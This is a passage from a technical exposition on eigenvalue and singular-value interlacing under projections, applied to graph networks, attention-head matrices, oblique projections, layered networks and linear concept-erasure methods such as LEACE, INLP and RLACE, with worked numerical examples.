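| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 8.94, 5.00, 2.16 | 36.5 | 25% |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 10, 6, 3 | 1 | 1% |

A random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space removes a share k/n of ‖W‖² on average. The average of Q over all such subspaces is the same in every direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of every Q add up to k, so the average is (k/n)I. Since ‖QW‖² depends linearly on Q, its average is (k/n)‖W‖². In the table k/n is 1/4, which the third direction matches exactly because it lies equally along all four pieces. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space remove 0.24% on average.

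The average share that a random subspace removes doesn't depend on the spectrum, but the spread around that average does. If all n singular values are equal, every subspace of dimension k removes exactly k/n. If only one singular value is nonzero, the share that one random direction removes has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean when n is large.

The same average holds for the variance of activations. In the two-dimensional covariance matrix, the edit removed 5 of the 7 units of variance, while removing a random direction would take out 3.5 on average. Dividing the share an edit removes by k/n compares it with the average share for a random subspace of the same dimension, but doesn't show what the removed subspace represents.

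### The theorem holds for the wrong subspace too

The proof does not depend on how a researcher chose the subspace, so the windows are the same for a well-estimated gender direction, a mislabelled one and a random one. Finding the new spectrum inside these windows is no evidence that the edit removed the intended concept, because every orthogonal projection keeps it there. The check can still catch coding mistakes, since a value outside its window means that the computation is wrong or that the projection was not orthogonal.

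The size of the change in the spectrum is no better as evidence. Suppose activations have variance 100 along a direction a and variance 1 along a perpendicular direction b, and the language of the text affects only the component along b. Projecting out b removes all the information about language but only about 1% of the variance, while projecting out a removes about 99% of the variance and leaves that information intact.

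Interlacing is enough when the answer depends only on the eigenvalues. Car-crash simulations advance in small time steps, and a common method becomes unstable if the steps are too long. For a structure with unit masses and no damping, the longest stable step is 2/√λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the structure's stiffness. Bach, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Stability conditions for the explicit integration…*, examined what happens when engineers project such a simulation onto a smaller subspace to save time. Projection cannot raise the largest eigenvalue, so it cannot shorten the longest stable step. If λ₁ falls from 100 to 64, the step can grow from 0.2 to 0.25. But Bach and colleagues caution that a stable simulation can still be inaccurate, because the projection introduces errors. They also derive the limit for a linearised system, and long steps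 can violate that approximation when the structure behaves very nonlinearly.

### Mean subtraction in graph networks

Machine learning researchers have used interlacing mainly to analyse matrices that already contain a projection, rather than to check edits. A graph neural network holds a vector for each node of a graph, such as each atom of a molecule, and updates it by combining the vectors of neighbouring nodes. If the node vectors are the columns of a matrix H, this combination is HM, where M encodes the graph. Some of these networks then subtract each feature's average over all nodes. This turns HM into HMP, where P projects out the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√n and n is now the number of nodes.

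In *GraphNorm*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2021) apply the eigenvalue theorem to MᵀM and conclude that the singular values of MP interlace with those of M. They also show that a remaining singular value can equal one of its two neighbours in the original list only if that neighbour has an input direction (the q of its piece σpqᵀ) perpendicular to the removed one. In the worked example, the 3 and the 1 remained because their input directions are perpendicular to (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2.

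Cai and colleagues argue from this result that subtracting the mean evens out the spectrum of M, and they hypothesise that this speeds up training. Interlacing supports part of the argument because, apart from the new zero, the largest singular value cannot rise and the smallest cannot fall, so the ratio between them cannot grow. Whether the ratio shrinks noticeably depends on the graph. Cai and colleagues computed the spectra of graphs sampled from several datasets and found them much smoother after the subtraction. They proved faster training only for a simplified linear network. In their experiments on real networks, normalising within each graph, which includes this subtraction, led to faster training on most datasets than two common alternatives did.

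The same paper describes graphs for which subtracting the mean is harmful. When a graph is highly regular, the mean carries information about its structure, and the projection deletes it. An extreme case is a graph of three nodes in which each node adds up the values of all three. Every entry of M is then 1, and its singular values are 3, 0 and 0. All three nodes receive the same sum, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing. The interlacing inequalities still hold, because they require the largest remaining singular value to lie between 0 and 3, and it is 0. GraphNorm, which Cai and colleagues propose, lets the network learn how much of the mean to subtract. They give no result about the spectrum after this partial subtraction.

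### Inactive neurons and output probabilities

A ReLU layer also performs a kind of projection. When ReLU sets a neuron to zero, it has the same effect on that input as zeroing the neuron's row of the weight matrix W. The layer therefore acts as PW, where P zeroes the coordinates of the inactive neurons. Which neurons are inactive depends on the input, but interlacing holds for every such P, so the layer never stretches the difference between two inputs with the same inactive neurons by more than a factor of σ₁(W). *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this to bound the gap between a network's training and test performance in terms of the singular values of its full weight matrices.

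Jia and colleagues also state that switching neurons off cannot lower the smallest nonzero singular value. This is true if no row of W is a linear combination of the others, but it can fail when a layer has more outputs than inputs. For example, deleting the first row of the matrix with the single column (1, 0.1) lowers its only nonzero singular value from about 1.005 to 0.1. This is consistent with interlacing, because the lower bound is the second singular value, counting one per output, and that value is zero.

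Interlacing also applies to how sensitive a classifier's probabilities are to its scores. Suppose a network assigns the classes probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, …), and let D be the diagonal matrix with these entries. The matrix D − ppᵀ measures how much the probabilities respond to small changes in the scores. It has the same eigenvalues as PDP, where P projects out the vector of square roots of the probabilities, which has length 1 because the probabilities add up to 1. The eigenvalues of D − ppᵀ therefore interlace with the sorted probabilities. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the eigenvalues are about 0.39, 0.23 and 0.

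*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) uses these inequalities to bound eigenvalues without computing them. For example, the largest eigenvalue is at least the second-largest probability. The paper combines such bounds to limit the error of replacing the matrix with its largest piece.

### Removing a cluster of token directions

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, studies the corresponding matrix for a language model. The model scores each possible next token a by the dot product of its final activation with a vector wₐ, then converts the scores into probabilities pₐ. Let vₐ be wₐ minus the probability-weighted average of these vectors. The matrix H is the sum of pₐvₐvₐᵀ over all tokens. Moving the final activation by a small amount δ changes the next-token distribution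 by about ½ δ·Hδ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The top eigenvectors of H are therefore the directions in which a small movement changes the prediction most.

If the token vectors were all perpendicular, the eigenvalues of H would simply be the numbers pₐ‖vₐ‖², one for each token. Picozzi sorts these numbers from largest to smallest, q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ …, and proves that

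a qᵢ ≤ λᵢ(H) ≤ b qᵢ + ε.

The factors a and b measure how far the leading token directions are from perpendicular, and both equal 1 when the directions are exactly perpendicular. The term ε accounts for the remaining tokens. In real models, likely tokens form clusters with strongly correlated directions, which makes these limits loose. With about 64 leading tokens, b had a median of 14 across 56 combinations of model and prompt, and a was always below ½. The eigenvalues were much closer to the prediction than these limits require, typically 0.87 times qᵢ.

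Interlacing lets us handle the clusters separately. We can project out a subspace of dimension k that contains a cluster's shared directions, then apply the limits to what remains of the token vectors to get limits on the eigenvalues μᵢ of the compressed matrix. Since λᵢ₊ₖ(H) ≤ μᵢ ≤ λᵢ(H), a lower limit on μᵢ is also a lower limit on λᵢ(H), and an upper limit on μᵢ is also an upper limit on λᵢ₊ₖ(H). Picozzi describes this as locating the original eigenvalues up to a rank shift of k. The limits become tight only if the remaining token directions are close to perpendicular, which we have to measure.

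The effect of the rank shift depends on position in the list. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues of H fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between ranks 2 and 80. If one removes four directions under that pattern, λ₆ is a third of λ₂, so μ₂ is known only to within a factor of three. But λ₄₄ is 91% of λ₄₀, so μ₄₀ is within 9% of λ₄₀. Removing a small cluster therefore leaves the top of the spectrum uncertain but hardly affects what one can infer about the middle.

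Picozzi also derives a lower limit that tolerates some overlapping directions without projecting them out. It uses a result closely related to interlacing, which is that adding a matrix of rank r with no negative eigenvalues moves each eigenvalue up by at most r places. If r eigenvalues of the leading tokens' overlap matrix are below ½, then λᵢ(H) is at least half of qᵢ₊ᵣ, as long as i + r does not exceed the number of leading tokens. This limit was available for the 64th eigenvalue in all 56 cases.

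These results concern the original model's matrix H, and the projection is only a step in the analysis. H depends on the next-token probabilities, which the compression PHP keeps fixed. Projecting the cluster's directions out of the final activation while the model runs would generally change the scores, and so the probabilities. The edited model would then have a different H, whose eigenvalues need not interlace with the original ones.

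## Where interlacing no longer applies

Interlacing for eigenvalues requires a symmetric matrix. The eigenvalue and singular value versions both require an orthogonal projection applied to the matrix's input or output, not between two matrices in a product. In practice, the matrices of attention heads are rarely symmetric, some erasure methods (including LEACE) generally use oblique projections, and an ablation inside a running network usually has layers on both sides. Without these conditions, a projection can increase quantities that it could not increase under interlacing, though weaker bounds remain.

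### Non-symmetric matrices

Let A have rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, −1), and it turns (1, −1) into zero. Applying A twice therefore gives zero for every vector, so its only eigenvalue is 0. The compression of A to the first coordinate is its top-left entry, which is 1, whereas interlacing would require every compression of A to have the eigenvalue 0.

The proof of interlacing fails here at its first step, which writes x·Ax as a weighted average of the eigenvalues of A. That step needs a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, but all the eigenvectors of A lie along (1, −1). Both eigenvalues are 0, so any weighted average of them is 0, but x·Ax is 1 for x = (1, 0).

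Singular values still interlace. The singular values of A are 2 and 0, so Thompson's inequalities for removing one direction on each side allow the remaining singular value to be anything from 0 to 2.

The compressed eigenvalues also stay inside the numerical range of A, which is the set of values that x·Ax takes over all vectors x of length 1. Because non-symmetric matrices can have complex eigenvalues, x may have complex entries, and the dot product uses the complex conjugates of the first vector's entries. If y is a unit vector in the kept subspace and PAPy = μy, then μ = y·PAPy = y·Ay because Py = y, so μ is in the numerical range. For the matrix above, the numerical range is the disc of radius 1 around zero, so no compression has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value.

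The numerical range sets the same limit for every compressed eigenvalue, whereas interlacing gives each one its own interval. *Ritz Value Localization for Non-Hermitian Matrices* (Carden and Embree, 2012) recovers some separate limits for individual eigenvalues. Let η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ … ≥ ηₙ be the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix (A + Aᵀ)/2, and list the compressed eigenvalues by real part, from largest to smallest. The i-th real part is then at most the average of η₁, …, ηᵢ, and there is a matching lower limit. Separately, the i-th largest absolute value among the compressed eigenvalues is at most (σ₁σ₂⋯σᵢ)^(1/i), where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ are the singular values of A.

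One of Carden and Embree's examples is the 3 × 3 matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All its eigenvalues are zero, its numerical range is a disc of radius 0.71, and η₁, η₂, η₃ are 0.71, 0 and −0.71. A compression to two dimensions has two eigenvalues, and the smaller real part is at most (0.71 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.35, so only one of them can be close to 0.5. Where interlacing applies, it gives tighter limits than these. For diag(10, 6, 3, 1), the second-largest eigenvalue of a compression is at most 6 by interlacing but at most 8 by their average.

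Some non-symmetric matrices do have perpendicular eigenvectors, with complex entries. A matrix with a full set of them is called normal. An example is the cyclic shift C, which moves the first coordinate to the second, the second to the third and the third back to the first. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, and its numerical range is the triangle with these corners. Removing the third coordinate leaves two eigenvalues of 0, at the triangle's centre. Complex numbers have no natural order from largest to smallest, so it isn't obvious what interlacing would mean here. According to *Normal matrix compressions* (2012), little of it remains when one removes a single dimension. If the compression is also normal and shares no eigenvalue with the original, all the original eigenvalues must lie on one line, with the new ones alternating between them. *Location of Ritz values in the numerical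 range of normal matrices* (2020) gives the smallest convex region that must contain one eigenvalue of a two-dimensional compression when the other is known, provided none of the original eigenvalues lies in the interior of the numerical range.

### Eigenvalue readings of attention heads

If the combined reading and writing matrix of an attention head has a positive eigenvalue, the matrix scales some vector without changing its direction. Elhage and colleagues treated mostly positive eigenvalues of a related matrix, which maps input tokens to next-token scores, as a sign that a head copies tokens. These matrices are not symmetric, so interlacing does not limit how this evidence of copying changes when a researcher projects a subspace out of the head.

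Suppose a head has the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its eigenvalues are both zero, but projecting the second coordinate out of both what the head reads and what it writes leaves an eigenvalue of 1. For the input (1, 0), the head writes (1, −1) before the edit and (1, 0) after it. It passes on the first coordinate at full strength in both cases, so the edit did not create the copying that the new eigenvalue suggests. The original eigenvalues are zero because applying A twice gives zero, but the head applies A only once to its input, so they don't show that it copies nothing.

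The head takes the dot product of its input with q = (1, 1) and outputs that multiple of p = (1, −1). Its singular value is the product of the lengths of q and p, which is 2 whatever the angle between them. Its eigenvalue along p is the dot product q·p = 1 − 1 = 0, which also depends on the angle. The projection deletes the −1 from this sum, so the eigenvalue rises to 1.

Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, show that a trained head's singular values leave much of its behaviour undetermined. They score each head's matrix T from 0 to 1 by how close TT is to a multiple of T. If TT = αT, every eigenvalue of T is either α or 0. In six language models, between 4% and 8% of heads scored at least 0.9, but no head did when they paired its writing matrix with another head's reading matrix from the same layer. In a second experiment, on all 7,304 heads of nine models,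 they scrambled how each head connects the directions it reads to the directions it writes. The scramble kept the singular values, the two subspaces and the angles between them, but the median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001. The singular value windows for any later projection are the same for the trained and scrambled heads, so we can't use them to distinguish the two.

### Oblique projections

If TT = αT and α is not zero, then T/α is a projection, because applying it twice is the same as applying it once. It is an orthogonal projection only if the head reads from and writes to the same subspace. In many recent models, groups of heads share one matrix for reading content. Feng and Li found high-scoring heads in such groups that approximate different oblique projections, all deleting the same subspace. Researchers also construct oblique projections on purpose, usually to protect another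 direction.

To delete one direction obliquely, we need two unit vectors. The measuring direction m determines how much to subtract, and the removed direction r is what we subtract. The map is

Eh = h − ((m·h)/(m·r)) r.

It sends r to zero and leaves every vector perpendicular to m unchanged. Let θ be the angle between the two directions, with signs chosen so that m·r = cos θ is positive. If m = r, then θ = 0 and E is the orthogonal projection. In general, the greatest factor by which E lengthens a vector is 1/cos θ:

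1. Let t be the unit vector perpendicular to m in the plane of m and r, so that r = cos θ m + sin θ t.
2. E leaves t unchanged and turns m into m − r/cos θ = −tan θ t.
3. A unit vector am + bt therefore becomes (b − a tan θ)t. Since a² + b² = 1, its length is at most √(1 + tan²θ) = 1/cos θ.
4. E leaves everything perpendicular to this plane unchanged, so no vector outside the plane grows by a larger factor.

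The vector that grows most has a = −sin θ and b = cos θ. It is perpendicular to r, so an orthogonal projection that removes r would leave it unchanged.

At 60 degrees, cos θ is ½ and some vectors double in length. With m = (1, 0) and r = (0.5, 0.87), E turns the unit vector (−0.87, 0.5) into (0, 2). Applying E to the output of the identity matrix changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0, whereas interlacing would require the larger one to stay at 1. In the two-dimensional example of the backdoor edit that Kim and colleagues use, cos θ was 0.8, so a vector grew by 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

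*The Angle Between Complementary Subspaces* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1995) proves that a nonzero projection has norm 1 if it is orthogonal and greater than 1 otherwise. For k removed directions, θ becomes the largest principal angle between the removed subspace and the measuring subspace. This is the largest angle between a vector in one and the vector nearest to it in the other. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) cites this as a known result.

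The factor is harmless at small angles (1.15 at 30 degrees) but grows quickly near 90 degrees, reaching 5.8 at 80 degrees and 57 at 89 degrees. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64 or less, so a measuring direction unrelated to the removed one would lengthen some vectors 64-fold or more. *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) describes the same problem in signal processing, where an oblique projection can greatly amplify noise that lies outside the subspace it keeps.

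The lower bound of interlacing still holds. Let P be the orthogonal projection that removes r. E changes a vector only by a multiple of r, so PE = P and therefore PW = P(EW). Since P never lengthens a vector, σᵢ(EW) ≥ σᵢ(PW), and interlacing for P gives σᵢ(PW) ≥ σᵢ₊₁(W). For k directions, the lower bound is σᵢ₊ₖ(W). The upper bound weakens to σᵢ(EW) ≤ σᵢ(W)/cos θ.

### A projection between two layers

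The third counterexample uses only orthogonal projections and involves no eigenvalues. The first layer, B = [1, −1]ᵀ, maps a single number x to two hidden values, x and −x. The second layer, A = [1 1], adds them, so AB = 1 − 1 = 0 and the input has no effect on the output. Applying the projection P that removes the second hidden coordinate breaks this cancellation, so APB = 1 and the output equals the input.

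In general, P + Q = I, so

AB = APB + AQB.

The signal through the two layers is the sum of what passes through the kept subspace and what passes through the removed one. If these contributions have opposite signs, deleting one can make the total larger. A researcher who sees the output grow after an ablation cannot conclude that the removed subspace was unused, or that the network responded to the edit in some way. (Language models do also compensate for ablations in their later layers, which is a separate effect.)

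The first counterexample used the same numbers. Multiplying them in the other order gives BA, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its eigenvalue along B is AB = 0, which compression changes to APB = 1.

Interlacing still holds for each layer separately. A and B each have one nonzero singular value, √2, and the projection reduces it to 1. The product's singular value rises only because of how the two layers' directions are arranged relative to each other, which can't be determined from their separate spectra. This can't happen when A = Bᵀ, because each hidden coordinate then contributes a square to x·BᵀBx, and squares cannot cancel. The singular values of BᵀPB are the squares of those of PB, so they can't exceed those of BᵀB.

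### What still bounds the product

The removed part AQB has rank at most k, which gives two inequalities that hold for any A and B:

σᵢ₊ₖ(AB) ≤ σᵢ(APB) and σᵢ₊ₖ(APB) ≤ σᵢ(AB).

Both follow from the Eckart–Young theorem. Take any matrix M and any matrix R of rank at most k.

1. Let M′ be the truncation of M to rank i − 1. By Eckart–Young, the largest singular value of M − M′ is σᵢ(M).
2. M′ + R has rank at most i + k − 1, and it differs from M + R by the same matrix, M − M′.
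3. No matrix of rank at most i + k − 1 is closer to M + R than σᵢ₊ₖ(M + R). Hence σᵢ₊ₖ(M + R) ≤ σᵢ(M).

Setting M = APB and R = AQB gives the first inequality. Setting M = AB and R = −AQB gives the second.

The first inequality is the familiar lower bound. The second is much weaker than its counterpart for a single matrix, because up to k additional singular values can exceed any given threshold. It also gives no upper bound on the k largest singular values of APB.

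Oblique projections satisfy the same shifted inequalities, because EW differs from W by a matrix of rank at most k. The table compares the three cases for one removed direction. W and AB both have singular values 10, 6, 3 and 1, and the hidden layer between B and A has more than four coordinates.

| Singular value after the edit | Orthogonal, PW | Oblique at 60°, EW | Between layers, APB |
|---|---|---|---|
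| Largest | 6 to 10 | 6 to 20 | 6 or more |
| Second | 3 to 6 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| Third | 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3 |

Chu and Chu (2004) prove in *Singular Value Reassignment with Low Rank Matrices* that rank alone implies nothing stronger than the two shifted inequalities. For any list of singular values that satisfies both, some change of rank at most k produces that list.

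Interlacing does not limit the top k singular values of APB. They are still at most σ₁(A)σ₁(B), because P never lengthens a vector. A slightly tighter bound follows from writing P = ½I + ½(P − Q), where P − Q reverses the removed component of a vector and preserves the vector's length. The largest singular value of APB is therefore at most the average of σ₁(AB) and σ₁(A)σ₁(B). In the example, this is the average of 0 and 2, and APB = 1 reaches it. The spectrum of AB can't supply a limit by itself, because multiplying A by 1,000 would leave AB at zero but raise APB to 1,000. All k values can also rise together. If we take k separate copies of the example, AB is still zero, but removing one hidden coordinate from each copy leaves k singular values of 1.

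Multiplying the smallest singular values of the factors gives a lower bound of zero when one factor is a projection, because a projection always lacks full rank. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which reviews such inequalities for use on deep networks, notes more generally that the lower bounds can be vacuous when a matrix lacks full rank. The shifted inequality avoids this problem by comparing APB with AB directly.

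### Residual layers and repeated projections

Real transformer layers are nonlinear, but if we simplify two successive layers to matrices B and A, they turn h into (I + A)(I + B)h. Projecting the stream between them gives (I + A)P(I + B), which differs from the original by (I + A)Q(I + B). Editing only the first layer's writing matrix gives (I + A)(I + PB), which differs by (I + A)QB. Both differences have rank at most k, so the shifted inequalities hold for both.

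Cancellation is also possible here, and it can involve the part of the stream that skips a layer. Suppose the stream has three coordinates and starts at (1, 0, 0). The first layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (1, 1, 0). The second layer computes the first coordinate minus the second, which is zero, and adds it to the third. If we project out the second coordinate between the layers, the second layer receives (1, 0, 0) and adds 1 to the third coordinate instead, so the stream ends at (1, 0, 1).

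You can infer little about a whole network's spectrum from one layer's, even without an edit. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a network of linear residual layers using stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the stable rank of the network's final features matches that of a single layer I + W to within a factor of κ₁²κ₂², where κ₁ and κ₂ are the ratios of the largest to the smallest singular value for the layers before and after it. If both ratios are 10, the factor is 10,000. A projection before or after the layer reduces the smallest singular value there to zero, which makes the factor infinite.

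Researchers often project the same k-dimensional subspace out of the residual stream after every addition. Each projection changes the overall product by a matrix of rank at most k, so s projections can shift the list of singular values by up to sk places. In an 80-layer transformer, projecting out a single direction after the embeddings and after each of the 160 additions allows a shift of up to 161 places.

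The cyclic shift C shows that the full shift can occur. If each of three layers acts on the stream as C (so W = C − I), together they return every coordinate to its starting place, and all three singular values of the product are 1. Deleting the third coordinate after every layer makes the output always zero, because each coordinate passes through the third place at some point and is deleted there.

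The compression of the whole product would have given a very different answer. CCC is the identity, so compressing it to the first two coordinates leaves both of them intact. For two layers, the compression of the product is PABP, while a network with a projection at every step computes

(PAP)(PBP) = PAPBP = PABP − PAQBP.

The missing term, PAQBP, is the part of the signal that B maps into the removed subspace and A maps back out. The product of compressions can also be larger than the compression of the product. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) squares to zero, so any compression of its square is also zero. But its compression to the first coordinate is 1, and every power of 1 is 1. To find the spectrum of a linear network with a projection at every layer, one therefore has to project each layer before multiplying the layers together.

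## What linear concept erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure uses labelled activations to choose which subspace to remove, so it can guarantee that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess after the edit. This guarantee depends only on the average activation of each class. Bounds on the spectrum, by contrast, hold for any removed subspace, so they give no information about a particular concept.

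### Three equivalent conditions

An affine predictor turns an activation x into one score per class, b + Ax. A loss measures how bad the scores are, given the true class. The loss is convex if the loss of an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A representation linearly guards a concept if, for every convex loss, no affine predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

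*LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label. For the proof, let class j have probability pⱼ > 0 and mean activation μⱼ, let μ be the overall mean, and let zⱼ be 1 for members of class j and 0 otherwise.

Equal means and zero covariance are the same condition. The covariance between x and zⱼ is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). Since pⱼ is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when μⱼ = μ.

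**Equal means make affine predictors useless.**

1. Within any class, the average loss is at least the loss of the average prediction. This is Jensen's inequality, and it requires a convex loss.
2. The average prediction within class j is b + Aμⱼ, because the predictor is affine.
3. If all class means equal μ, this average is b + Aμ for every class, which is a constant prediction.
4. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least that of a constant.

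**If class means differ, some affine predictor beats every constant one.** Unequal means make the covariance c between x and some zⱼ nonzero. The best constant prediction of that zⱼ is pⱼ, with squared error pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Predicting pⱼ + εc·(x − μ) instead changes the error by −2ε‖c‖² + ε²c·Σc, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For small positive ε the first term dominates, so the error falls. *LEACE* proves the same for cross-entropy, so logistic regression can also beat the best constant prediction whenever the means differ.

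### What the premises exclude

The error rate is not a convex loss, and a linear classifier can have a lower error rate than guessing even when the class means are equal. Suppose an activation is a single number. In class A it is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, and in class B it is always 0. Both means are 0, so the activation linearly guards the class. But if the classes are equally common, labelling activations above 0.5 as A and the rest as B is correct 87.5% of the time.

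AUROC, a common score for classifiers, has the same problem. It is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. In the example it is 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. It also notes that if a probe is trained to the optimum of a strictly convex loss on the data used to fit the eraser, it outputs a constant, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. This result follows from the algebra and is not evidence about new data.

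When classes have equal means, every affine score has the same average in each class, but error rates can still differ. *LEACE* reports an experiment on biographies, using embeddings from BERT, an early transformer. Before erasure, the rate at which a classifier correctly identified people's professions typically differed between men and women by 0.198. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Refitting the profession classifier after erasure raised the gap to 0.158.

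The guarantee also covers only affine predictors. If a feature is ±2 in one class and ±1 in the other, with each sign equally likely, the class means are equal, but squaring the feature reveals the class.

Finally, the means must be equal on the distribution where the predictor is used. Means that are equal over a whole population can still differ within a subgroup. An edit at one layer also changes the activations at every later layer, so *LEACE* erases a concept throughout a model one layer at a time. It fits and applies the edit at the first layer, computes the next layer's activations from the edited ones, and fits again. Edits fitted separately on the unedited model may not guard the concept when applied together.

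### Deriving LEACE

An edit that maps each activation x to Ex + b changes the activations' covariance with the label from c to Ec, so it guards the concept exactly when Ec = 0. Many edits meet this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

*LEACE* includes an example with four equally likely activations. The label is +1 for (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and −1 for (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first coordinate is independent of the label, and the second equals the first plus the label. All means are zero, the activations' covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and their covariance with the label is c = (0, 1). The edit takes three steps.

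1. **Whiten.** Multiply each activation by Σ^{−1/2}, the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is the inverse of Σ. The results have variance 1 in every direction, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Here Σ^{−1/2} has rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 3)/√5 and (1, 0) becomes (3, −1)/√5.
2. **Project.** In the new coordinates the covariance with the label is Σ^{−1/2}c = (−1, 2)/√5. Remove this direction with an orthogonal projection. Both (1, 3)/√5 and (3, −1)/√5 become (2, 1)/√5, and the other two activations become (−2, −1)/√5.
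3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by Σ^{1/2}, the inverse of Σ^{−1/2}. This gives (1, 1) twice and (−1, −1) twice.

The whole edit turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁). Each of the two remaining activations occurs once with each label. If the mean is not zero, the edit subtracts it before the first step and adds it back after the last, so the mean never changes.

To see why no other erasing edit changes the activations less, let s be the whitened component along Σ^{−1/2}c. It carries all the covariance with the label, and the whitened components perpendicular to it are uncorrelated with both s and the label. Every original coordinate is a weighted sum of these components. To be uncorrelated with the label, an edited coordinate must give s zero weight. Changing any other weight would only add to the squared error. Dropping s alone therefore minimizes the squared error in each coordinate, and so minimizes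 the total for any weighting of the coordinates.

For a binary concept, the three steps reduce to the oblique projection formula

Ex = x − ((m·x)/(m·c)) c, with m = Σ⁻¹c,

for activations with mean zero. The measuring direction m is the one that least-squares regression would use to predict the label. The removed direction is c, which is parallel to the difference between the class means. In the example m = (−1, 1), which recovers the label exactly, since x₂ − x₁ is the label.

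### Why one direction is enough for two classes

With two classes, all the covariance with the label lies along the difference between the class means. Removing that direction makes the means equal, which is enough by the equivalence. With q classes, the covariance vectors span at most q − 1 dimensions, because the deviations weighted by class probability, pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), sum to zero. LEACE removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags.

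A concept can also be a continuous quantity, such as a person's age. The guarantee then holds only for squared error, and the number of directions to remove is the rank of the covariance matrix between the activation and the concept, regardless of how large the covariances are. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example with small covariances in which the concept is a vector and its covariance matrix C with the representation is invertible. The only matrix E with EC = 0 is then the zero matrix, so exact LEACE deletes the entire representation.

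### Other linear erasers

Mean projection removes the same direction c as LEACE, so it also guards a binary concept, but its projection is orthogonal. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends it to several classes by projecting out all the covariance vectors. Both methods agree with LEACE if c is an eigenvector of Σ, because m is then parallel to c. Otherwise LEACE changes the activations less. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves the agreement in the special case where the activations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. In *LEACE*, using the method to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL raised it to 3.24, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69.

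Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) projects out the direction that its classifier uses. If the classifier is fitted by least squares, that direction is m rather than c. In the four-point example, projecting out (−1, 1) replaces both coordinates of each point with their average. The points labelled +1 become (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and those labelled −1 become (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The class means still differ, so INLP needs a second step, which removes the only remaining direction.

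*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves for regression that INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions to remove. In practice, INLP can remove many more directions than needed. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP on part-of-speech tags removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

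RLACE, Ravfogel and colleagues' own method, treats erasure as a game. One player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss, and the other tries to maximise it by choosing an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of directions. For regression on a single number, the solution is to project out c, after which the best predictor's error equals the variance of the label. Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for classification, so they let the second player also choose averages of projections, which makes the problem convex in each player's choice, and improve the two choices in turn. *LEACE* reports that RLACE came close to perfect erasure of gender from BERT embeddings, but took about 100 times as long as LEACE.

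The table applies these methods to the four-point example, where the total variance is 3. It also includes SPLINCE, for a task described below.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Total variance left | Guards the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, RLACE for regression | (x₁, 0) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| INLP, one step | both replaced by their average | 0.5 | 2.5 | no |
| INLP, two steps | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | yes |
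| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 1 | 2 | yes |
| SPLINCE | (x₁, 2x₁) | 2 | 5 | yes |

### Preserving a task

Erasing one concept can damage another that correlates with it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this interference as the fraction of the second concept's predictability lost when the first is erased. Suppose the four-point example has a task label y that is set to x₁ half the time and to the erased label otherwise. A linear predictor explains 50% of the variance of y before LEACE and 25% after, so the interference is one half.

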